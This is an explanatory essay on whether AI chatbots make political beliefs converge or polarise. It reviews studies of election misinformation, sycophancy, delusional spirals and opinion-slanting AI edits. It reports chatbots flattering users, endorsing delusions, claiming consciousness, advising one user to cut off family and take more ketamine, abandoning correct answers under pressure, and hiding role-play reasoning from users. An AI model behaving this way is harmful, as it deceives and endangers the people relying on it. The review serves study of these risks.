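Answers about how to vote are among the easiest to check, because a deadline or an address is either right or wrong. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October 2026, 14% of their answers on voting logistics were wrong or out of date. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have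 been inactive, but the nonprofit says it got similar results on the web version. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

Answers about the news had more problems. In a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common problem was sourcing, which was missing, misleading or incorrect in 31% of the answers, while 20% contained major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated information. Newer models may do better, although the voting test shows that errors had not disappeared by late 2026.

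Whether such errors leave people worse informed depends on what they would have read instead. The UK's AI Security Institute found that 13% of eligible voters had used AI chatbots to research political issues around the 2024 general election. In randomised experiments with 2,858 people, its researchers compared asking a chatbot about political issues with searching the web. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, and improved by about the same amount.

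This result is compatible with the broadcasters' findings. People can still learn a good deal from an answer with a bad citation and one wrong date, and web searches lead people to errors too. But even if chatbots increase people's knowledge on average, a chatbot's error can cause a voter to miss a registration deadline.

For the hopeful view to be right, AI advisors would also have to do more than match web search, because people could already search the web during the years when social media supposedly divided them. For AI advisors to do better, people would have to consult them more often than they searched the web, or use them instead of social media feeds and partisan channels.

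### The argument for convergence

In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Dylan Matthews sorts communication technologies by whether they make a population's views of reality diverge or converge. He counts the printing press among those that make views diverge, because it let readers compare texts and notice contradictions that a medieval monk could never have seen. Social media does the same by showing each user a different selection of posts. American network television had the opposite effect. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions in use at dinner time were showing one of three newscasts, all with a similar outlook.

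Matthews expects LLMs to work more like network television. Companies train them on very similar collections of text, so different models tend to describe the world in similar ways. Each model also behaves much the same for most people, because most don't give it a lot of context. About half of ChatGPT use is asking it questions rather than having it write or do something, so these similar answers reach many people. The argument requires only that the answers push users, on average, towards the same view.

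Matthews's example is the death of Renee Good, whom an immigration agent shot in Minneapolis while she was driving. People arguing on X about the video of the shooting asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, whether she had tried to run the agent over. Grok said she had not, which displeased many conservatives in the discussion. Matthews reports that Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers.

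The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* adds that a handful of companies dominate advanced AI development and hire from the same few thousand researchers, who carry similar training methods from company to company. The models' training data also gives a lot of weight to newspapers, Wikipedia and scientific journals, and post-training teaches the models to follow mainstream expert opinion.

The philosopher Dan Williams develops this last point in *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, an essay from March 2026. His central claim is that social media shifted power from experts to the masses and that LLMs "shift influence back towards expert opinion" (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*). Matthews predicts that people will come to agree more, and Williams adds that they will move towards the views of experts.

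Expert opinion was available before chatbots, but it was hard to use. A resident of the invented city who doubts that a driving charge would cut traffic cannot call a transport economist, and may not want to read a report that doesn't address that doubt. A chatbot can respond to it immediately, answer follow-up questions and stay polite, while people who correct each other online are often contemptuous. According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, Williams sees chatbots as an accidental version of the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed a century ago to gather facts and explain them to citizens.

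Social media companies earn money when people keep scrolling, whether or not the posts are true. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, argues that AI companies have a commercial reason to be accurate, because they build first for businesses, and lawyers, bankers and consultants will not pay for a model that gets facts wrong. This argument seems right for questions about tax law, but it is less clear that the incentive protects answers about politics, where few business customers would notice an error and ordinary users may prefer a chatbot that agrees with them.

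Williams calls the thesis highly speculative, and Matthews is not fully confident in it either. It holds only if chatbots give people of different politics much the same answer, people believe that answer, and the answer is better than what they would otherwise have heard.

### A test with simulated users

The journalist John Burn-Murdoch tested the first of these conditions in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, published in the *Financial Times* in March 2026. He drew on tens of thousands of survey responses about policy and society and used 61 policy questions. He found that all the chatbots he tested nudged people away from the most extreme positions. Grok steered conversations towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek steered them towards the centre-left. The chatbots still moderated the views of hardliners on both sides when they knew the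 user's politics.

The "people" in this test were LLMs. The organisational scientist James Rosen-Birch explains in UnHerd (2026) that Burn-Murdoch told half of these simulated users what to believe, based on survey data, and had all of them discuss political subjects with each chatbot. He then calculated each user's final view by giving a weight of 80% to the initial position and 20% to the chatbot's response:

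final view = 0.8 × initial view + 0.2 × chatbot's response

Suppose one resident of the invented city rates the driving charge 90 out of 100 and another rates it 10. The table shows the formula's results for three kinds of chatbot.

| Position the chatbot takes | Supporter (was 90) | Opponent (was 10) | Gap (was 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 with both | 83 | 19 | 64 |
| 75 with the supporter, 35 with the opponent | 87 | 15 | 72 |
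| 95 with the supporter, 5 with the opponent | 91 | 9 | 82 |

A chatbot that takes the same position with everyone always narrows the gap by a fifth, because the formula assumes it will. A chatbot that leans towards each user's opinion also narrows the gap if its responses are less extreme than the user's view, and widens it only if they are more extreme.

The test shows that chatbots' responses to committed partisans were, on average, more moderate than the partisans themselves, which was not guaranteed. But it doesn't measure how far real people move. Burn-Murdoch based the 20% weight on the levers study, and Rosen-Birch objects that this study measured the effect of models instructed to persuade, not models answering questions. A real hardliner might move much less than 20% of the distance, or dismiss the answer as biased and not move at all.

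Rosen-Birch also objects that one LLM talking to another is a poor model of a person being persuaded. This matters less than it seems, because the formula doesn't include the reactions of the simulated users, who only had to ask questions the way partisans would. But real partisans might get more extreme responses than the simulated users did if they ask more leading questions or keep pressing until the chatbot gives in.

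### Experiments with real people

Chatbots can bring opposing camps closer together when instructed to argue against each user's view, as they were in Velez and colleagues' overt conversations. But those chatbots were persuaders, so an ordinary advisor might not have the same effect. The closest evidence on advisors is still *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, in which agreement rose with opposing arguments and fell with flattery.

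Affective polarisation may depend less on arguments than on who seems to be making them. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans choose a political issue and write down their position. A chatbot then discussed the issue with them for up to four exchanges, posing as a member of their own party or the other one, and either agreeing or disagreeing with them. The researchers expected people's feelings to change most when the chatbot disagreed with them as a member of their own party or agreed with them as a member of the other.

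The comparison group talked to a chatbot that posed as a member of their own party and agreed with them. Relative to that group, a chatbot that posed as an opponent but agreed with people reduced affective polarisation by 5.3 points, where the average before the conversations was 47.5. It also reduced the distance they perceived between the parties on the issue by 9.6 points. A chatbot that posed as a fellow party member but disagreed reduced affective polarisation by 3.1 points, mainly by making people feel less warm towards their own party, which some would not consider an improvement.

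People felt less hostile even though their own positions on the issue did not measurably change. They found the conversations that challenged their expectations less satisfying, which is a problem for any company that wants to offer such conversations. In a follow-up at least four weeks later, almost all the effects had disappeared.

Part of the measured difference could also arise because people in the comparison group became more partisan after chatting with someone from their own party who agreed with them. The experiment had no group that discussed a neutral topic, so it cannot separate this effect from any benefit of the other conversations. The researchers present the chatbots as a way to study how political conversations work, not as a treatment for polarisation. Ordinary chatbots, unlike those in the experiment, do not claim to be Republicans or Democrats.

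### Asking Grok whether a post is true

X is a good place to look for convergence outside an experiment, because people there can consult a chatbot in the middle of a dispute. The Argument reports that users ask Grok to check posts thousands of times a day. On one day, the posts they asked about included a false claim that Keir Starmer and Bill Gates wanted to eliminate livestock by 2030 and a true one about how much air-conditioning companies mark up refrigerant.

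For *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand studied about 1.67 million such requests that users made to Grok or a rival chatbot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. When both chatbots rated the same post, they agreed only 53% of the time. In 14% of cases, one rated the post true and the other false.

That is much less agreement than you would expect from Matthews's argument. But users mostly ask about disputed posts, and professional fact-checkers disagree about those too. In a sample of 100 posts, human fact-checkers agreed with each other 64% of the time, while Grok agreed with them 55% of the time and Perplexity 58%. Models may well give the same answer about what a video shows and still differ over whether a politician's claim about the economy is misleading.

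The researchers also ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading an AI's fact-check made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. When participants knew that the fact-check came from Grok, their response depended on their party, but this did not happen with Perplexity. The same answer can therefore divide people if they associate the chatbot with one side.

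### When the experts are wrong

The television era is an awkward model for the hopeful view, because people who shared a picture of the world had fewer ways to discover what was wrong with it. Matthews recalls that CBS's chief fired the reporter Howard K. Smith in 1961 for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were protesting racial segregation in Alabama. Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) notes that the broad agreement of those years also helped the US government wage a war "in the name of lies".

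Defenders can reply that a chatbot, unlike a newscast, will explain a minority view to anyone who asks. It can also help people question individual experts. In *Power to the laypeople!*, Page (2026) expects AI to weaken experts' authority, citing Didier Raoult, a French scientist who promoted hydroxychloroquine as a remedy for COVID-19 and answered critics by pointing to his own status. Page and Williams could both be right, even though their predictions sound opposed. A chatbot that reports what most researchers think would strengthen the consensus and make it harder for any one expert to rely on credentials.

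This reply works best when the experts disagree in public. If they all make the same mistake, a model trained on their writing will probably repeat it, and people would have to know an alternative existed to ask about it.

### Leaning left and leaning towards what exists

The consensus in the training text is also largely liberal, according to The Argument, in the broad sense of favouring individual rights and an open society. In an experiment by the journalist Kelsey Piper, ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek gave liberal, secular answers to the same 15 questions even in languages whose typical speakers do not share those values. One analysis rated Grok 4 as slightly further left than Claude, despite Musk's efforts to move Grok to the right.

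Burn-Murdoch's test put Grok on the centre-right, so these measurements do not agree. Relying on any single score would be a mistake, because a chatbot's score depends on the questions and on where the researcher places the centre, and xAI has changed Grok several times.

A chatbot's answer can lean toward one side and still be factually correct. If researchers broadly agree that driving charges reduce traffic, a chatbot that tells people so is accurate even if one party dislikes the conclusion. The lean matters more for attitudes, where there is no correct answer for people to converge on. In the first row of the table above, the chatbot narrows the gap between the residents by 16 points but also raises their average support for the charge from 50 to 51. Supporters of the charge might call this moderation, while opponents could fairly call it a small push toward the supporters' side. Even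 if nobody intended that push, it matters who could deliberately make it bigger.

Chatbots may also favour whatever policy is already in place. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes a study in which Wynes, Shah and Milardović of the University of Waterloo gave six chatbots dilemmas about climate policy. In one, a political staffer asks whether to make wind turbines pause during bird migration, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1%. In another version, the pause is already in force and the staffer asks whether to repeal it. The researchers collected 28,800 answers across 24 such scenarios, varying the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%.

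The chatbots recommended a policy about 70% of the time when it already existed, but only 34% of the time when it was new. Differences between the chatbots explained just 6% of the variation, so they largely share this tendency to favor existing policies. The researchers found no strong sign of it when they asked for recipes or advice on home heating.

The stated trade-off was the same in both versions of these dilemmas, although caution about change is often reasonable because repealing a policy has costs and people may have planned around it. If the result extends to other subjects, AI advisors would tend to tell residents of a city without a driving charge not to introduce one, and residents of a city with a charge to keep it. Each city might become more united, and the two would agree less with each other.

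### Refusing the answer or shopping for another

People can ignore an answer they dislike, as many of those arguing with Grok seem to have done. The Reuters Institute found that 44% of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. This gap probably exists partly because people who distrust chatbots avoid them, so the people who least trust mainstream sources may also be hard for an AI advisor to reach.

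Making a chatbot sound more balanced might help. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports on research in which people who believe in conspiracy theories tended to trust a news chatbot that presented several viewpoints. But Dubey, one of the researchers, warns that this approach can give fringe claims the same weight as scientific consensus. A chatbot that won sceptics' trust by treating climate change as an open question would bring people together by misrepresenting the science.

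Users can also ask for the answer they want. In the Verasight poll, about 8% of adults said they used chatbots to gather information to win an argument. If a supporter and an opponent of the driving charge each ask for the best case for their own side, both will get good arguments and may end up further apart. The Argument accepts that people can use the same few models for opposite purposes, but compares this to printing, where a few institutions controlled the presses while books contradicted each other. The comparison supports the claim that AI centralises control over information, but gives little support to the claim that AI brings beliefs together, since Matthews uses the printing press as the classic example of a technology that drove them apart.

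People could choose a chatbot for its politics, as they choose a news channel. Burn-Murdoch says his results hold after accounting for partisan differences in which chatbots people use, but the chatbots he studied were all fairly close to the centre. The results might not hold if companies sold models with strong political views, although xAI's experience suggests that this is hard to do well. After the company told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, it praised Hitler within days, and xAI had to reverse many of the changes.

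### Agreement on the wrong answer

The Argument concedes that people can share a view of reality that is false, but adds that ChatGPT's mistakes resemble those of a confused Wikipedia editor more than those of a conspiracy theorist. Such mistakes are less alarming but harder to spot, because they fit with what a reasonable person has already heard.

Users would probably not catch many of an AI advisor's errors. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, people didn't notice even when an assistant was always wrong, unless the researchers revealed the correct answers. Someone who repeats a chatbot's wrong date for a historical event will rarely find out, and friends who check it with the same chatbot may all get the same wrong date. Checking separate sources would give them a chance to notice the discrepancy.

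## Can AI advisors feed extreme or delusional beliefs?

Sycophancy works against the convergence that Matthews expects from AI advisors, because a sycophantic chatbot's answer depends on what the user already thinks. Supporters of the driving charge hear that it is sensible and opponents hear that it is unfair, so both become more certain.

### Why chatbots agree with their users

During post-training, developers often ask people to rate a model's replies, then train the model to produce more replies like the highly rated ones. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People tend to prefer replies that agree with them, so the training rewards agreement as well as accuracy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds that companies have little commercial reason to change this, because agreement encourages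 people to keep using a chatbot.

Ratings are probably not the only cause. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, suggest that a model may treat a request for help with an idea as a request to support it. LLMs also learn to produce text that fits what came before, so a user's stated opinion can make agreement more likely. Batista and Griffiths cite a study of seven model families in which the models agreed 64% of the time on average when users merely stated a wrong answer as their opinion.

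Chatbots seem more likely to join in with a user's delusion in long conversations, possibly because they have more earlier text to stay consistent with. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested this by replaying real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. Adding 100 earlier messages raised the rate of delusional replies, such as endorsing an implausible belief or claiming to be conscious, by about four percentage points. It had no clear effect on sycophantic replies, such as telling users that their ideas were historically important.

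Memory features, which carry information from one conversation to the next, could have a similar effect, because a new conversation would start with the user's earlier suspicions in it. The evidence for this is indirect. When the researchers replayed the conversations to GPT-4o without memory, 50% of its replies were delusional, compared with 86% of the original replies, most of which also came from GPT-4o. The lack of memory may explain part of the gap. But the researchers had picked conversations in which the original replies were harmful, so new replies would probably have been delusional less often anyway.

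### What flattery does to people's judgement

Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models thousands of requests for advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour. On average, the models affirmed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The material included 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged each of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

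The researchers ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Compared with people whose chatbot disapproved, those whose chatbot endorsed their actions rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they had been, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The other two experiments, in which people imagined themselves in someone else's dispute, found larger effects. Flattery had the same effect whether people thought the reply came from an AI or a human.

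The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may come from criticism rather than flattery. The researchers had found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

Participants rated the flattering version's replies as 9% to 15% better, trusted it more and were about 13% more inclined to use it again. They often described it as "objective" or "fair", so they may not have realised that it was mostly repeating their own view.

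*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's political attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with disagreeable chatbots made them less extreme and less certain. People chose the sycophantic chatbots and considered them unbiased, but considered the disagreeable ones highly biased. The experiments didn't measure how often ordinary chatbots agree with people about politics.

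People enjoyed these conversations because the chatbot validated them, but their attitudes became more extreme because it presented one-sided facts. If a company trained a chatbot to stop complimenting users, much of its effect on their beliefs could therefore remain.

*Designed to Agree* (Slachmuijlder, 2026) describes a survey of more than 2,000 people in 70 countries, in which 77% wished AI were better at offering other viewpoints and corrections. They may mean it and still pick an agreeable chatbot when they have a choice. But disagreement does not have to be unpleasant. The paper also describes experiments by Hruschka and Appel with 1,035 Americans, in which a chatbot challenged people's political positions. When it also acknowledged their views and asked them questions, their positions became less extreme and they became less hostile to opponents.

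Batista and Griffiths tested whether a chatbot's choice of examples can mislead people even if every example is genuine. They asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6, which was that all three numbers must be even. Many people given this puzzle guess a narrower rule, such as "numbers that go up by two". An example like 8-10-12 seems to confirm that guess, although it fits the true rule equally well. Participants guessed three times, saw a new example from the chatbot before the second and third guesses, and rated their confidence in each guess from 0 to 100.

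| Examples the chatbot gave | People who found the rule | Change in average confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever GPT-5.1 chose without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Chosen to fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Chosen to contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The ordinary chatbot had about the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Random examples made people far less confident, which was appropriate because most still had the wrong rule. But this was a number puzzle with nothing at stake, and people may respond differently when the subject is politics or their own lives.

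### How a suspicion becomes a conviction

A delusional spiral is a series of chatbot conversations that leaves someone highly confident in an outlandish belief. Suppose a resident of the invented city suspects that a toll company bribed the mayor to propose the driving charge. She asks a chatbot whether this is possible. It calls the question perceptive and mentions, correctly, that the mayor met the company twice. She becomes more confident and asks how the mayor could have hidden the money. The chatbot lists ways to hide a payment, and she starts looking for signs of them. With each new question, she assumes something that the chatbot had only suggested in its previous answer.

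Nobody was trying to convince her of anything. If she had started by defending the mayor, the same chatbot would have given her evidence that the mayor was honest.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to test whether poor reasoning is to blame for such spirals. A Bayesian reasoner assigns each belief a probability and updates it according to how much more likely the new evidence would be if the belief were true than if it were false. An ideal Bayesian always does this calculation correctly.

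Suppose the mayor is honest, and the resident is an ideal Bayesian who starts out 50% sure that there was a bribe, which means odds of 1 to 1. If the mayor were corrupt, 60% of the facts about the mayor's dealings would look suspicious. Because the mayor is honest, only 40% do. A suspicious fact is 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if the mayor is corrupt, so each one the resident hears multiplies her odds of a bribe by 1.5. Each innocent-looking fact divides them by 1.5.

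She brings up her suspicion 25 times. Each time, the chatbot finds two true facts and mentions one of them. An impartial chatbot picks at random, so it mentions a suspicious fact 40% of the time. A sycophantic one mentions a suspicious fact whenever it has found one. Both facts look innocent 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), so it mentions a suspicious fact in the other 64% of its replies.

| Chatbot | Suspicious facts she hears | Innocent-looking facts she hears | Odds of a bribe | Her belief in the bribe |
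|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 10 | 15 | 1 to 7.6 | 12% |
| Sycophantic | 16 | 9 | 17 to 1 | 94% |

Everything the sycophantic chatbot told her was true. Her only mistake was to assume that it picked its facts impartially. If she had known exactly how it chose them, the same 25 facts would have lowered her belief to about 5%. The chatbot always looked for a suspicious fact to mention, so she would have treated the suspicious facts as weak evidence and taken each innocent-looking one as a sign that it had found nothing suspicious.

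Chandra and colleagues used the same probabilities to simulate 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. The more strongly simulated users held a view, the more likely they were to voice it, so a few early replies could push them in either direction. With an impartial chatbot, they almost never became 99% sure of the false belief. When the chatbot was always sycophantic and could invent evidence, half of them did. Fewer did when the chatbot was restricted to true facts, but still more than with an impartial chatbot, even when only a tenth of its replies were sycophantic.

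Warning users also helped only partly. Simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic, but not how often, spiralled much less. They could recognise a chatbot that nearly always flattered them, but one that did so occasionally still misled some of them. Chatbots that presented only selected facts fooled them more often than chatbots that made things up, probably because selection is harder to detect.

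The simulated users had no friends, newspapers or second chatbot to consult, so the model can't be used to estimate how many real people will spiral, though it does show that good reasoning is not enough protection. The model can explain how someone becomes convinced of something false, but not why they stay convinced after their family shows them that they are wrong. Psychiatrists define delusions as fixed beliefs that do not change in the face of conflicting evidence, whereas an ideal Bayesian would change her mind if she saw enough of it.

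### What happens in real spirals

The most detailed evidence comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), which used an LLM to help analyse the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The logs contain 391,562 messages, and most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and 37.5% attributed great importance to the user or their ideas. About half of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel.

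Conversations went on more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest as they did after other messages. The researchers suggest such messages may keep people talking, but people who were already deeply involved may also have been more likely to send and receive them.

In some cases, the model may have treated a conversation as fiction while the user took it literally. DelusionEval examined the written reasoning of Qwen3.5, an open model, and found that the model often justified its harmful replies by treating the exchange as role play or creative writing. The user would see the reply but not this reasoning.

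All the newer models in DelusionEval gave fewer delusional replies than the original chatbots, but none avoided them entirely. The rate was 16% for GPT-5.4, 64% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% for a version of Grok 4.20. Progress was uneven, since GPT-4o (50%) did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo (32%). These rates come from some of the most troubled conversations the researchers could find, so they are weak evidence about ordinary use.

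### How common are spirals, and do chatbots cause them?

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how often chatbots contribute to delusions. Chandra and colleagues report that the Human Line Project, a support organisation, had documented almost 300 cases, and that serious cases had been linked to at least 14 deaths. The study of chat logs cites a review of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients whose mental health a chatbot may have harmed. Both counts miss people who never reported a problem, and both may include people who would have become ill anyway.

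AI companies can see far more conversations, but their figures often measure something broader. Anthropic estimated that 2.9% of conversations with Claude involve emotional support, advice or companionship, and most of these presumably have nothing to do with delusions.

Even an accurate count of delusional users would not show how many delusions chatbots had caused. Suppose one adult in 10,000 develops a psychotic illness each year for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Among 700 million chatbot users, that would be 70,000 people a year, and many of them would probably talk to a chatbot about their delusions. To measure the chatbots' contribution, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who do not use chatbots, and find out which users were ill before they started.

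Individual cases are hard to interpret for the same reason. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office work and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he cut ties with his family and took more ketamine, which can itself distort a person's sense of reality and may have contributed. Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery, both eventually suspected that their chatbots were flattering them, but their delusions continued.

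The evidence that chatbots can worsen a false belief is stronger than the evidence that they can make a healthy person delusional. Experiments show that one-sided agreement makes ordinary people more certain, and in the logs, chatbots repeatedly endorse delusions. Some psychological theories of psychosis also predict that an exaggerated idea is more likely to become a delusion if other people validate it without question. But the most direct test would be unethical, because it would randomly assign vulnerable people to a chatbot that encourages their delusions.

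### Companions and communities of believers

A belief that chatbots are conscious could spread more easily than many delusions, which are hard to share because they concern one person's life. All 19 people in the logs treated their chatbot as conscious, and in all but one case the chatbot claimed to have feelings or implied that it was conscious. Strangers could therefore pick up the same belief from similar chatbots and already share it when they meet online.

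Some users did want to spread their beliefs to other people. One tried to found a church and wrote as a prophet who would unite figures from several religions. Two wanted to tell the media, security services or scientific institutions about their discoveries. Researchers cannot tell from chat logs whether these users convinced anyone else. Costello and colleagues found that people were reluctant to post conspiracy theories, and the same reluctance might slow the spread of these beliefs, although someone with a firm delusion may worry less about their reputation.

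AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship or romance, could influence beliefs more gradually. In a November 2026 Gallup study of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice (Gault, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 2026). In a separate survey in 11 countries, over a third of respondents used AI companions, and most of those users found it easier to confide in the AI than in some of their friends or relatives (Crossmap News, *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion*, 2026). Among US adults who are online, 27% make significant emotional or social use of AI, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026).

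These surveys did not measure whether companions change what people believe. In the Gallup study, about 93% of young people had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of them know someone who could contradict a chatbot. In most countries, users were more likely to rate their AI companionship medium than high. The greater worry is people with few other confidants. Young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but the study could not show whether loneliness leads people to AI companions or using them makes people lonelier.

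### How chatbots can both moderate and mislead

In Burn-Murdoch's test, chatbots nudged simulated hardliners towards the centre, which seems to contradict all this. The difference is partly because the test covered public policy, where models can draw on the mainstream opinion in their training text. If a user believes their neighbours are spying on them, the training text contains nothing about those neighbours, so the chatbot has little to go on except the user's own account.

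How much someone talks with a chatbot also matters. Someone who asks one question about the driving charge will probably get the chatbot's usual answer. Some people in the logs exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within months, so much of the text the model was continuing consisted of their own ideas and the chatbot's earlier agreement with them.

Average opinion can also become more moderate while a few people become deluded. If chatbots moved 999 residents of a town five points towards the centre and convinced one other that the mayor was part of a worldwide conspiracy, a survey of average opinion would show only the moderation. At that rate, a chatbot with a billion users would mislead a million people.

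A hardliner who keeps arguing may get a chatbot to agree, even on a well-documented subject. Batista and Griffiths cite a study of medical and mathematical questions in which models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed.

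## How do small influences add up across a whole society?

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure only the people who talked to the AI. Outside an experiment, people who talk to an AI also talk to their friends, vote alongside others who may have consulted the same chatbot, and write some of the text that companies use to train the next models. A shift of one or two points per person could therefore grow, fade or cancel out. Researchers mostly study this with mathematical models, because they cannot randomly assign whole societies to different chatbots.

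### Does AI slant the posts it edits?

Many people use AI to edit what they write. LinkedIn, for example, offered to improve its users' posts for more than two years before dropping the feature in 2026. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, tested whether such edits change the opinion a text expresses as well as its wording. They collected posts and arguments that people had written on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control and nuclear energy. They then asked nine LLMs to improve the posts or turn the arguments into posts while keeping the writer's voice and meaning. Five text classifiers together scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), before and after the edit.

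The edits were slanted in consistent directions. When Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, improved people's posts, it made them more favourable on every topic except atheism, where it made them less favourable. Models from different companies had largely similar slants, perhaps because they had learned from much the same text. Similar slants would not cancel out when people use different chatbots.

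A model's stated opinion only roughly predicts how it will edit posts. The correlation between the two was 0.41, and on atheism the models expressed a positive opinion but edited posts in the opposite direction.

The classifiers matched the human labels for 87% to 90% of the original texts, so individual scores are unreliable, but averages over hundreds of posts are more reliable. Some of the measured slant might also come from tone. If a model removes an insult from a post against feminism, the post may score as less opposed to feminism even though its argument is the same. As a check, the researchers told the models to take various ideological viewpoints. The slant in favour of abortion weakened and even reversed as the instructions became more conservative, which suggests that the scores track opinion. But the researchers did not ask human readers what opinion the edited posts seemed to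 express, or test how often writers would accept the edits.

### What happens when everyone gets the same edit?

To work out how such edits add up, Tsirtsis and colleagues extended a model that the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, each person has a fixed starting opinion. They repeatedly update their current opinion by averaging this starting opinion with what their neighbours in the network express:

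new opinion = w × starting opinion + (1 − w) × neighbours' average expressed opinion

The weight w measures stubbornness, from 0 for people who adopt the average of what they hear to 1 for people who ignore everyone else.

In the extended model, an AI edits every opinion on its way from writer to reader. It turns an opinion x into:

mx + (1 − m)v

Here v is the AI's neutral point, the one opinion it leaves unchanged, and m is the weight the writer's own opinion keeps.

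Suppose everyone in the invented city starts at 0.5 on the driving charge, and the AI has v = 0.7 and m = 0.9. One edit moves a post from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.52, a change that few readers would notice. If residents give their starting opinions a weight of only 0.1, a round of reading edited posts moves them to 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.52 = 0.518. Their next posts express 0.518, the AI edits these to about 0.536, and reading the edited posts moves everyone to about 0.533. Each round moves opinions less than the last, and they settle at about 0.595, where the pull of people's starting opinions balances the pull of the AI.

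If everyone is equally stubborn and neighbours influence each other equally, the total shift is the shift from a single edit multiplied by:

(1 − w) ÷ (1 − m(1 − w))

| Weight on starting opinions (w) | Single-edit shift multiplied by | Opinion settles near |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 0.595 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.538 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.518 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.502 |

With these edits, the network amplifies the slant only if w is below about 0.47, and damps it if the population is more stubborn than that. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" that everyone has and whose opinion never changes. In this example, the AI can pull the city towards 0.7 but never past it, so the model predicts a drift towards the AI's own position rather than an extreme.

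The researchers also simulated a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, basing the edits on how Gemma had changed real posts. When 60% of users had AI edit their posts on abortion, average opinion shifted by up to 8.9 times the average effect of a single edit. That shift could still be small, because a single edit may have very little effect. The shift was greatest when the population was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side.

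### How realistic is the network model?

The result depends heavily on w, which nobody has measured among people who read AI-edited posts. Other researchers have tested the Friedkin-Johnsen model on people, but without an AI editing what they said to each other. Ten months after the contest with debaters, most of the AI's effect on opinions had disappeared. This could be because people's starting opinions still influenced them strongly, but they will also have heard other arguments in the meantime.

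The basic version of the model also assumes that everyone uses the AI for every post, accepts its edits and takes other people's edited posts as their real opinions. It assumes that people always move towards what they read, although a hostile post can put readers off, and that no news or election interrupts the process. In a real city, residents would also discuss the charge in person, where no AI edits what they say. Most of these differences would probably weaken the effect. But the effect could be stronger if writers come to believe the edited version of their own post, which the model leaves out.

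Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large study of real users on a platform. A good test would give some communities a slanted AI editor, some a balanced one and others none. Researchers would record how many edits writers accept, what readers think the writers believe, and whether people who never use the editor change their opinions too. They would have to assign whole communities rather than individuals, because otherwise the control group would read edited posts by people in the other groups. A similar test could cover AI explanations that appear alongside posts, such as X's "Explain this post", which Tsirtsis and colleagues audited separately.

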